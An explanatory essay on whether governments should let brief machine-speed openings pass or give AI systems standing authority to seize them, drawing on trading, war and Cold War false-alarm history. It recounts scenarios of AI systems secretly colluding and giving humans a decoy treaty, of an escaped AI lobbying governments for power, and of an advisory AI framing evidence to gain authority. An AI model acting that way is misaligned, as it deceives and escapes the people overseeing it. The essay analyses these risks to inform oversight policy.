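# Letting brief openings pass rather than delegating to AI to seize them

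## What is a fast window, and what does it mean to let one pass?

People already use AI systems to compete against each other in trading, in bidding, and in attacking and defending computer networks. Competition between machines creates openings that last minutes or seconds, while companies and governments still take hours or weeks to decide. Anyone who wants to use such an opening has to give an AI system authority to act before the opening appears, and will otherwise miss it. The question is whether missing these openings is worse than giving up control to catch them.

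In this invented case, two rival AI systems, A and B, compete for computing power, money and influence, either for different owners or for goals of their own. Both have grown too strong for any government to dictate terms to them. A attacks B and knocks out most of its data centres, and B needs forty minutes to restore itself from backups. During those forty minutes, a group of governments could force lasting concessions from B, such as inspectors in its data centres and a shutdown switch in government hands. Afterwards, B is as strong as before and has no reason to agree to anything. But the governments need two days, because analysts have to confirm what happened, ministers have to confer, and each government has to accept the same terms.

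The forty minutes are a *fast window*, an opening for advantage that closes before people can deliberate and act on it. Whether a window is fast depends on *decision time*, the time a person or institution takes from learning of an opening to acting on it. A window that stays open for *w* minutes is fast for a decision maker who needs *d* minutes if *w* is smaller than *d*. Here *d* is 2,880 minutes, 72 times the length of the window. Governments that cut their decision time by nine tenths would still need almost five hours. The same forty minutes might be enough for one commander with full authority and a clear picture of events.

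A window too short for people to deliberate in can be long enough for an AI system. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI researchers that think at about 50 times human speed. At that speed, an AI could do about 33 hours of thinking in forty minutes, and a hundred days of thinking in the governments' two days. The gap has already begun to open in military forecasting, where, according to United Nations University, adaptive algorithms now compress decisions that once took hours of human deliberation into seconds or less.

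*Forgoing* means deciding in advance to let fast windows pass. Neglect has the same effect during the forty minutes, since B recovers either way. But only governments that have chosen to forgo can prepare for the loss, explain it to their citizens and revisit the policy next year. Forgoing is meant to protect *agency*, people's continuing ability to decide what happens and to reverse what they or their agents have decided. Reversing matters as much as deciding, so people lose part of their agency if an AI system obeys every new order but nobody can undo the commitments it made last month.

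### Three choices, and why people must make them early

Suppose the governments have their own AI system, C, which monitors A and B. They can let the window pass, have C propose terms for people to approve, or let C act.

If they let the window pass, they give up the concessions. They spend their two days working out what happened and end up with whatever leverage they had the day before.

Having C propose terms and people approve them may be a workable compromise for a window of several hours, but it is harder in forty minutes. If C takes five minutes to spot B's weakness and draft terms, thirty-five minutes remain. No group of governments can approve anything that quickly, so they must already have authorized a duty officer to accept for all of them. That officer has to judge terms that C worked out from far more data than a person can read in the time. *The Limits of Human Oversight at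 Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion piece on military AI in The Cipher Brief, describes the dilemma. Redoing the system's work takes away the speed advantage, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it serves little purpose.

The piece illustrates this with a case that involves no AI. Microsoft employed "digital escorts" in the United States who formally entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding what they were entering. Review of that kind adds delay without adding safety. The Cipher Brief grants that a quick look catches errors anyone would find absurd, and the duty officer would presumably notice if C had confused A with B. But a quick look can't establish whether C's terms were wise. Under time pressure, then, approval tends to turn into one of the other two choices, because a real review outlasts the window and a hasty one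 effectively lets C act.

Letting C act catches the window only if people arranged it beforehand, because nobody can arrange it in forty minutes. Testers must have checked how C behaves in similar situations, ministers must have given it power to bind their governments, and engineers must have connected it to the networks it would use to press its demands. As The Cipher Brief points out, trust in such systems comes from testing, deliberate attempts to make them fail, and trials under realistic conditions, and that evidence does not exist for most of the autonomous military systems now in use or under discussion. Catching fast windows therefore requires *standing delegation*, authority that people give an AI system before any window opens so that it can act when one does.

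If a window like B's opened once a month, C would use its special authority for 480 minutes a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the time, but would hold that authority all year.

The breadth of the mandate is another difficulty. A narrow rule ("if B loses more than half its computing power, demand inspections") is fairly safe, and governments could give it to a human duty officer and do without C. But it catches only the openings that somebody foresaw. A mandate for unforeseen openings has to be broad, and research on delegation suggests that broad mandates are hard to justify. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) models a person deciding whether to hand decisions to an AI system whose values and beliefs may be off. To delegate every kind of decision, that person must trust the system's beliefs totally even if its values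 match, and needs near-perfect alignment if they don't. A mandate for "any window involving A or B" is much narrower than that, but each widening brings it closer.

Governments that never discuss the matter let every fast window pass, just as if they had decided to, because they have no C with powers in place.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Standing delegation ranges from a spam filter to a system that conducts diplomacy. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft posted for comment in March, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people put AI systems in a position where the systems could defeat them if they chose to, so they have to rely on the systems not choosing to. In a *decision handoff*, people let AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs off on them.

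His small examples come from his own programming. He made a small trust handoff when he let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, write most of a codebase. Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could plant security holes he would never notice, but he thought it probably wouldn't. Later he made a small decision handoff when he stopped choosing things like file structures. He gave the model a goal and pressed tab to accept each suggestion, unless he could tell within two seconds that it was insane.

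The large examples come from AI 2027, which Kokotajlo helped write. In that scenario, in September 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4, a system far better than people at programming and hacking. Agent-4 helps secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders, and is assigned to design its own successor. People still give the orders, but if Agent-4 is disloyal, they have probably already lost, so Kokotajlo puts the trust handoff at about this point.

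The decision handoff comes in July 2028, in the version of the story where OpenBrain slows down to make its systems safer. A later system, Safer-4, formally obeys an Oversight Committee, but it negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong and persuaded them. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted vizier, where the king has legal authority but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war.

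In AI 2027, no person sees the window in which the treaty is negotiated. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and offers to betray it. The two systems quickly agree on how to divide the resources of space and draft a decoy treaty for the public. Only then do they report back, Safer-4 truthfully and DeepCent-2 with the decoy story, and the people on both sides approve a finished deal. AI 2027 is presented as a forecast and does not endorse many of the actions it describes.

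In the forty-minute case, letting C act is a decision handoff on one subject. Whether it is also a trust handoff depends on how strong C is, and a system that can force terms on B within forty minutes can probably force terms on the governments too. Kokotajlo accepts that a decision handoff could in principle happen without a trust handoff, if other AI systems and human monitors kept the deciding systems in check, but he finds such an arrangement hard to imagine. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes "full deference" as the far end of a range, where people rely on AI for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power. Short of that, they can defer on some tasks and keep others. Some researchers would make the handover early and on purpose.

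Kokotajlo expects the people who run AI programmes to get the timing wrong in both directions, trusting AI while the risks are still high and holding on to decisions long after their involvement mostly gets in the way. He calls this a "hot take" and says he is not confident of it.

A commenter called Onni objected that both terms are slippery. One ideal in the draft is never to hand over trust at all, because AI systems watch one another. Yet the draft's range of trust handoffs includes, at the mild end, a set of diverse AI systems that watch one another and could win only by colluding. If that counts as a handoff, someone who says "never hand over trust" and someone who thinks the handover is inevitable may not disagree about anything. Onni worried that people would exploit this ambiguity. When challenged on the bold claim that a very risky handover is bound to happen, they could retreat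 to the near-truism that the AI systems in an automated economy could take over if all of them coordinated, then return to the bold claim as if they had defended it. A company's employees could also destroy it if they all acted together, but hardly anyone would say that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and whether one AI system or several competing ones hold power.

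Kokotajlo liked the comparison with employees, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own wording, and asked for alternatives, but he denied that the concepts are untestable. The objection is strongest against sentences like "the trust handoff happens in September 2027", which give a date to something gradual. It matters less when the terms describe one particular grant of authority, because people can then write down what C may do, who can revoke the permission, and how long revoking it takes.

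### The two views

Both sides accept that people who do not delegate will miss fast windows. They disagree about what the misses add up to.

The argument for letting a window pass is that doing so usually loses one advantage, which may come up again or prove to be worth less than it seemed. An AI system given the authority to seize the window keeps that authority when no window is open, and people may be unable to withdraw it once the system has enough power. The governments may also not be the ones who gain. If C extracts the concessions from B and the governments cannot control C, then C holds the leverage over B, and the governments face a stronger system than the one they started with.

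Nobody seems to have published exactly this claim, that missing the windows is a smaller loss than the agency given up to catch them. The nearest argument is in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion*, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre argues that AI grants power as a tool does only up to a point, and that as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it absorbs power instead. He thinks whoever builds superintelligence first would soon lose control of it, if they ever had any. He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of a fast-growing company, so the firm has moved on before each decision arrives. But the essay is about the race to build such systems, and it recommends no policy. Concluding that people should let brief openings pass takes a further step, which is much easier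 to defend for very powerful systems than for a trading program.

The case for delegating is that when one group of governments lets a window pass, A or another actor whose AI systems have permission to move will use it. The *fastest delegators*, the actors who give AI systems the most authority soonest and so act at machine speed, take the openings that cautious governments leave. Their gains help them win the next window, and sooner or later one window is *decisive*, which means that its winner gains a lead that others cannot later undo. After that, the governments that kept their agency can use it only on questions that no longer matter much. On this view, declining to delegate only affects whose machines decide, because machines will decide either way.

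The Cipher Brief comes close to this view when it warns that full human control against an opponent at machine speed "guarantees we lose before we can control anything". But it rejects full autonomy without adequate trust, because nobody could undo the resulting errors, and it confines its argument to a class of decisions that begins with cyber defence. War Room (2026), an essay for the US Army War College, argues that even if people are the better decision makers, direct human control will work badly in the conditions AI-enabled combat creates. The US War Department's AI memorandum of January 2026 tends toward the same view.

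An AI system that wanted authority would also have a strong reason to make this argument. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with help from the AI Futures Project, describes an AI system called Agent-4 that the United States has shut down as probably disloyal, but copies of it have escaped. Agent-4 writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offers its services, and tells them that if they decline, the countries that accept will quickly leave them behind. More than a dozen governments start using it for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks, as tensions rise, many countries have put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. The story is fiction, so it gives no evidence of how likely any of this is, and an argument can be sound whoever makes it.

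## What does a missed window usually cost?

A missed window sometimes causes a single loss and sometimes also leaves people less able to seize the next one. If a company lets an opening pass and its rival earns £1 million from it, then spends the money on a party, the company's loss is *one-off*. Its chances at the next opening are unchanged, so missing a hundred such openings costs a hundred times as much as missing one.

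If the rival spends the money on faster computers, the loss may compound. If each window makes its winner 1 per cent stronger relative to the company that stayed out, the winner is twice as strong after about 70 windows. That takes almost six years at one window a month, which leaves time to notice and respond, but only ten weeks at one a day.

A *decisive* loss is permanent and results from missing a single window. Compounding losses can also become permanent, but with some warning first. Letting windows pass looks like it does little harm if nearly all losses are one-off, but it looks reckless if losses compound quickly or one window is decisive.

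Nobody has measured the losses from missed windows when powerful AI systems compete, but people have measured similar losses on stock exchanges and in the history of war.

### Trading races

High-frequency trading firms run computers that buy and sell within millionths of a second. When news moves a share's price, offers to sell at the old price may remain for an instant, and the firms race to accept them before the sellers cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much it costs everyone else.

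Earlier researchers could not see the races because the usual exchange data leave out failed attempts, such as an order to buy that arrived too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

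An event counted as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either all of them tried to take the standing offer, or some tried to take it while others tried to cancel it.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

The last condition is the hard one, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers therefore asked whether the second trader could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the quickest trader needed another 29 to respond to the result. If a second message arrived before both times had passed, its sender could not have known the result of the first. The researchers also set an upper limit of 500 microseconds, in case the exchange was running slowly.

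Shares in one of the hundred largest companies had 537 races a day between trading firms, about one a minute. Random message arrivals would produce only one or two near-collisions a day, so coincidence explains very little of the racing. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46. A day's races in one company's shares lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for 22 per cent of the day's trading by value. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

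The average race was worth about £2. Only one in ten was worth more than about £7, and one in five had lost money a second later. Spread over all trading outside races, the winnings came to a charge of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about this charge when saving for retirement.

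The charge matters more to large investors. The researchers estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They also calculate that ending the races, for instance by collecting orders into frequent auctions, would make trading on demand 17 per cent cheaper.

Much of the cost falls on traders who leave offers standing. Traders outside the top six firms supplied 58 per cent of the volume taken in races but did only about 20 per cent of the taking. In the researchers' model, a slow trader who has posted a price loses every race over it, and covers the loss by quoting everyone slightly worse prices. A government would be similarly exposed if it made an open-ended promise, such as an offer to sell computing power at a fixed price, that a fast AI system could call in at the worst moment. A government that leaves no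 such offers open loses less by letting a window pass.

The exchange's rules keep almost all losses one-off. The winner of a race gains £2 but no power over the loser, which keeps everything else it owned. Losses may compound slightly, since a handful of firms win most of the races and can spend the proceeds on more speed. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that the winners have good reason to defend the rules that pay them. But none of the roughly three million races in the 43 days studied gave its winner control of the market. The rules would not have allowed that, so its absence isn't strong evidence that decisive windows are rare. When A knocks out B's data centres, nobody is enforcing any rules, so the study is a poor guide to what the next loss would look like. It applies best to AI systems that compete inside institutions that still protect property and contracts.

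### Investors who never race

The economist William Sharpe published a more general reason not to worry about speed in 1991. Investors have since treated his argument as almost beyond question, according to the CFA Institute article *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025).

Sharpe divides investors into two groups. Passive investors hold every share in a market in proportion to its total value, so that a company making up 3 per cent of the market makes up 3 per cent of their holdings. Everyone else is active. If passive investors hold a fraction *s* of the money, the market's return *R* is the weighted average of the passive return *P* and the active return *A*:

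*R* = *sP* + (1 − *s*)*A*

Passive investors hold the same mix of assets as the market, so *P* equals *R*, and *A* must therefore equal *R* too. Before costs, the average actively managed pound earns the same as the average passively managed pound. After costs it earns less, because research and trading cost money. If the market returns 8 per cent, and costs are 0.1 per cent for passive investors and 1 per cent for active ones, the passive investor earns 7.9 per cent and the average active investor earns 7 per cent.

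An active trader who catches a window gains at the expense of another active trader, and the return of someone who just holds shares stays the same. Holders lose money to faster traders only when they trade. At the rate Aquilina and colleagues found, someone with £100,000 in shares who trades a tenth of it in a year would lose about 50 pence.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the argument assumes a market that never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers add and drop companies. Passive investors have to trade to keep up, and active investors can profit from trading with them. Being slow therefore costs an investor something, and it costs more when the market's composition changes quickly. Pedersen adds that active managers as a group may be worth their fees, because they help direct money to where it is useful.

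Pedersen's correction is small for share portfolios, but ownership is a much bigger obstacle to applying the arithmetic to AI rivalry. A passive investor is safe because it owns part of every winner, so if one company takes customers from another, the investor gains on the first roughly what it loses on the second. Governments that let windows pass own no part of A or B. They would be closer to the investor's position if they taxed both or held shares in both, but A would have to keep paying, and in the forty-minute case A is already too strong for any government to dictate terms. The arithmetic also covers only money, while forgoing is supposed to protect control, and a shareholder with a fixed percentage of a company's profits may have no say in what the company does.

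### States that could have attacked

States have no exchange to enforce rules between them, so a missed opening could do them far more harm. In the early 1980s, American strategists worried that the Soviet Union would use a temporary advantage in missiles to attack. In response, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow wrote *Windows of opportunity* (1984), which compared cases in which one state had a military advantage over a rival. He concluded that leaders seldom attack just because they can.

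Germany showed restraint in 1905. Russia, the ally of Germany's rival France, had lost a war to Japan and was facing revolution at home, so Germany had perhaps its best chance in a generation to fight France without much danger from the east. It quarrelled with France over Morocco but accepted an international conference and did not attack. Germany may have given up an easier war by waiting. By 1914 Russia was recovering quickly, and Germany's leaders went to war partly because they feared that their country's position would only get worse. That decision helped bring about the Kaiser's loss of his throne.

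Unlike Lebow, who chose cases, Dan Reiter went through the wars between states since 1816 in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He looked for pre-emptive wars, which begin mainly because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike, and found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. One reason he gives for their rarity is that a state that strikes first harms itself politically, which can outweigh the military advantage.

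A later count produced very different results. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and classed 19–33 per cent of them as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share rose from 15–18 per cent in the nineteenth century to 30–39 per cent after 1945.

Most of the gap between Reiter and Lindley comes from what they counted. Lindley included preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects a threat to grow over the years. He used databases that label each state as content with the existing order or keen to change it, and if a contented state attacked a discontented one, he classed the attack as pre-emptive or preventive. He acknowledges that he could not separate the two types, because the databases do not record how imminent the threat was. It can be true both that states rarely attack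 within days of a perceived threat and that they fairly often attack to stop a rival from growing stronger.

Both counts include only wars that took place, so neither can show how many openings states let pass. That would require a list of the occasions when a state could have attacked and did not, and most of those left little trace. The counts do give some evidence of what the seized openings were worth. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won 55 per cent of the 79 wars counted, 43 per cent of the 47 since 1900, and only 33 per cent of the 23 since 1945. They assume that states start wars in order to win them, so they treat the losses as a sign of miscalculation. On these figures, a government that declined to start a war after 1945 gave up about a one-in-three chance of winning.

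The figures probably make restraint look a little too good, since a state that gets what it wants by threat alone never appears in a list of wars. Lindley also found that states starting pre-emptive or preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, so many of them were weak and perhaps desperate. A strong state with a real opening might do better. For example, Paul argues in *Time Pressure and War Initiation* that President George H. W. Bush and his advisers attacked Iraq in January 1991 under intense time pressure, because they expected to lose advantages by waiting. They won within weeks.

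All of these openings lasted for weeks, months or years, so leaders had time to deliberate. None was a fast window in the sense used here, so the evidence bears only on how much is lost when an opening is missed. It may understate that loss for AI systems. Starting a war is expensive, even for the winner, whereas an AI system that breaks into a weakened rival's data centres may risk little and could try again the next week. If so, more of its openings would be worth taking, and its gains would compound faster than a state's.

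### The American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have tried to keep that monopoly by threatening the Soviet Union or attacking it before it had a bomb. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners. Its advocates tended to be cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

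Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) covers the years after the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, when the United States was still far ahead in bombs and in the means of delivering them. Trachtenberg shows that officials expected this lead to run out, and that until about 1954 they discussed acting before it did, more seriously than people later supposed. The American government repeatedly decided against it, which makes this one of the clearest historical cases of deliberately letting an opening pass.

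Quester's *Nuclear monopoly* (2000) sets out the case that American restraint did serious harm, because a war fought with a few crude atomic bombs in the 1940s would have removed the danger of a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. The later war never came, but the United States and everyone else lived through an arms race and four decades of risk. That risk counts as a harm even though the disaster did not happen. If the chance of such a war was one in five, then the expected harm of refusing to act in the 1940s was a fifth of the harm of a thermonuclear war. A preventive war, however, would certainly have killed a great many people. Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, describes Quester as examining every hypothesis about why the Americans held back.

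Other historians doubt that there was much of a window to miss. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, argues that the American atomic monopoly was far weaker than it looked, because the United States had little means of using it. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly also did not stop Soviet leaders from cutting the land routes to the western-occupied parts of Berlin in June 1948. Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* treats the blockade as a puzzle, because Soviet leaders could have waited until they had a bomb.

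The argument from the arsenal's weakness is less convincing than it seems, because that weakness was partly a choice. A government set on preventive war would have built more bombs and more aircraft to carry them. The number of bombs in 1948 shows what the United States could have done with the forces it had, but it is much weaker evidence of what the country could have done after three years of preparation. An AI company that decides to forgo such an opening will likewise lack the systems it would need to act, and later observers may conclude that it never had a chance.

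The United States also benefited from its atomic monopoly without using it, so letting the window pass did not mean giving up everything the monopoly offered. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, describes how the monopoly let the United States avoid hard choices about its armed forces, since the country could manage threats to its security without an effort like that of the Second World War.

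When the American nuclear monopoly ended, the Soviet Union began to catch up but did not gain an irreversible lead, so the loss to the United States was large but not decisive. This was probably because nobody else could use the monopoly while the United States declined to. Rivalry among AI systems may be different. When B is down for forty minutes, A may be ready to do what the governments decline to do.

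### Losers missing from the record

In the trading races, other people seized small windows under strict rules, and during the atomic monopoly nobody seized a large one. The worst case for people who let a window pass would be a large one that a rival seizes with no rules to limit the damage. History must contain such cases, but the losers may be missing from the records that researchers use.

Lindley's 79 wars come from the Correlates of War project, a database that political scientists have built since the 1960s. For the years before 1920, the project counts a country as a state only if it had at least half a million people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Many of the African and Asian kingdoms that European empires conquered fail that test, so their last wars are missing from the project's list of wars between states. Some of those kingdoms may have had a chance to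 expel the Europeans while there were still few of them, but others may never have had one because of disease or the difference in weapons. We can't tell from the 79 wars how many kingdoms belong in each group, and those that missed a chance would be the strongest evidence against letting openings pass.

France shows that such losses happen even to countries that stay on the list. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany where treaties barred him from keeping soldiers. The German army was still weak, but French generals told their government that a serious response would need a large mobilization, and the government did not use force. Four years later Germany defeated France in six weeks. Historians disagree about whether a French advance in 1936 would have stopped Hitler, but it would probably have been easier than anything France could have tried in 1939. France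 recovered only because its allies won the war. For an AI system in France's place, with no allies to restore it, the loss might have been permanent.

The market evidence also leaves out some of the losers. Aquilina and colleagues note that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades as late as the 1990s and early 2000s. By 2015, when their data begin, machines did almost all of that work. The study measures what speed costs the people who remain, most of whom were never trying to be fast, and omits those who had made a living from being quick by human standards, many of whom lost the whole business. Letting windows pass costs pennies for someone who only holds what the market produces, but far more for someone who lives by winning them. A government might manage to be in the first position, but an AI company whose customers want the best system is closer to the second.

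Leaving out those who raced and lost can also make racing look better than it is. Comparisons of investment funds often omit funds that closed, which tend to have done badly, so active managers as a group look better than they were. Disasters among states that seized a window are harder to overlook. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an oil embargo was draining its reserves and its leaders thought they had to fight soon or not at all. By 1945 it had lost its empire and was under occupation. A fair count would therefore add decisive losses both among those who seized a window and among those who let one pass.

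Even a small undercount of the worst losses can change the estimated average loss. Suppose a hundred countries each miss one window, and ninety-nine lose 1 per cent of what they have while one loses everything. The average loss is about 2 per cent, but a historian who studies only the surviving countries will find 1 per cent, about half the true figure. If two countries lose everything, the average rises to about 3 per cent, and the historian still finds 1 per cent.

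The atomic case has the same problem in an extreme form. If the cold war had ended in nuclear war, far fewer historians would be alive to discuss whether American restraint was worth it. We can therefore infer little about how likely nuclear war was from the fact that people can now look back calmly.

In the invented example, the usual loss is 1 per cent whether or not the vanished country is counted. Most of the evidence from markets and wars also supports the view that most missed windows cause only small losses. The average loss, however, depends on how often a window is decisive, and both the exchange's rules and the lists of surviving states tend to hide decisive windows.

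## Can anyone tell in time which windows matter?

If missing most windows does little harm but missing a few is catastrophic, the obvious policy is to seize only those few. That requires somebody to recognise a decisive window while it is still open. Nobody has good records of attempts to do this among rival AI systems. But Cold War governments had only minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun, and they have since declassified much of what happened.

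When a country is warned of incoming missiles, its leaders have a brief window to launch their own before the incoming ones destroy them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), puts the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine could arrive sooner.

The officers on duty had an easier task in one respect than the governments watching B. Nobody doubts that a mass nuclear attack matters, so the officers only had to decide whether the attack was real. The governments would also have to decide whether forty minutes of weakness could change anything lasting. Historians still disagree about that in the case of the Rhineland, ninety years later.

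### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. A test scenario had entered the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays an explanation by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. Officers at two other command centres noticed a problem within sixty seconds because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no launches. Officials declared the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

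A president might have had less than six minutes to order retaliation. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a later head of the CIA, who put the time at three to seven minutes. In Gates's account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

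Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) links it to June 1980. On either date, acting on it would have meant a nuclear strike on a country that had launched nothing, and the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated.

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. It went blank, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, a Pentagon screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

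A chip worth less than 50 cents caused the error. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Hart and Goldwater list three signs that exposed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command centres were seeing different attacks.

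All the command posts concluded within minutes that the information was false, but ending the alert took 33 minutes. According to the 2023 reconstruction, NORAD judged the information false at 2.40, yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer still convened senior commanders to assess the threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. On 6 June the false numbers reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week.

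Starting the engines was reversible, and Hart and Goldwater call it prudent. They deny that the United States came close to nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber attacked. Those steps would have meant retaliating for an attack that no sensor had detected.

The Soviet Union had a similar alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked satellite warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that radar alone gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites, which had entered service that year, were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. A siren sounded, the word "LAUNCH" lit up, and the system eventually reported five American missiles.

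Petrov told his commander that the alarm was false. He later described how unsure he had been in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He trusted ground radar more than the satellites, and it had not confirmed a launch, but it could detect missiles only well after they took off. He also reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Forden and colleagues think the satellite probably mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of missile engines.

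If Petrov had confirmed the warning, his superiors would have received it as genuine during one of the tensest months of the cold war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the same reporters that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. It could wait because enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. So confirming the warning might have led to a higher state of alert but no launch, though Petrov could not have known that.

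### What the officers' success proves

Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles. That reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of mass attack he would have taken seriously, because somebody had written the test scenario to resemble one. A plausibility check can catch the odd numbers a broken chip produces, but not something designed to look like an attack. In both American cases, the check that worked was a separate line to the sensors.

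Even that check can fail. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and one seemed to be headed for the United States. The sensors correctly reported missiles in flight, so comparing them would not have shown that the launch was harmless. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, warns that such false indications could recur because no design covers every exception. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in criticisms summarised by the National Security Archive, suggests that officials might have been much quicker to believe a computer error if it had coincided with real Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

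Hart and Goldwater also counted how often the command posts conferred about a possible threat to North America. The posts conferred 78 times in 1979 and 69 times in the first half of 1980, and none of the 147 cases was an attack. The officers therefore rejected every false window, but they would have had the same record if they had dismissed every warning without checking it. Nobody knows whether they would have recognised a real attack in time. Hart and Goldwater worried about this, and asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

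### Errors, traps and interested advisers

In the forty-minute case, C tells the governments that B has lost most of its data centres. C could be wrong. B might have moved its work to other sites, and C mistook the silence for damage. The governments would then present demands to B while it was at full strength, and would have shown B what they meant to do when it was weak.

Governments could guard against this kind of error much as the Americans did, with a separate connection to physical sensors. A data centre that stops working uses less electricity and gives off less heat, so grid meters and satellite images could confirm that B was down. These checks would have to be set up beforehand. The officers who spotted the 1979 error within a minute already had satellite data arriving on their screens. The conference of 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. If confirming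 B's collapse took that long, the governments would have eight minutes left to make their demands.

Sensors can't show whether B would honour its concessions afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a related point about treaties in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, such as the neutrons a warhead emits, but nobody has an equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Whether the window is decisive depends far more on such behaviour than on how many machines are running.

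A rival may also have staged the opening. Traders already do this to each other's programs by "spoofing", which has been illegal in American futures markets since 2010. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel. Other people's programs react as if the price were about to move, and he trades against them, which works better the faster they react.

B could fake a collapse by switching off its own data centres for forty minutes. The meters and satellites would confirm the outage, because it would be real. When C moved in, B would learn which of its networks C had already entered and what C could do there, and would have an excuse to retaliate. A might also have reason to exaggerate B's weakness so that the governments would attack its rival.

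B could also use fake collapses to get through a real one undisturbed. If it staged one every week, officials would soon stop believing in them. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The problem is hardest to detect when it lies with the adviser. C reports the window, and if the governments act on the report, C gets to use powers that otherwise go unused. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception by an AI system as systematically misrepresenting information to gain some advantage. C would have a motive to deceive, but it would hardly need to lie. It could describe an ordinary window as decisive, put the evidence against acting at the end, or report only the openings in which it had a part to play. An honest C could also mislead the governments if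 its developers had trained it to find openings, since it would probably find too many.

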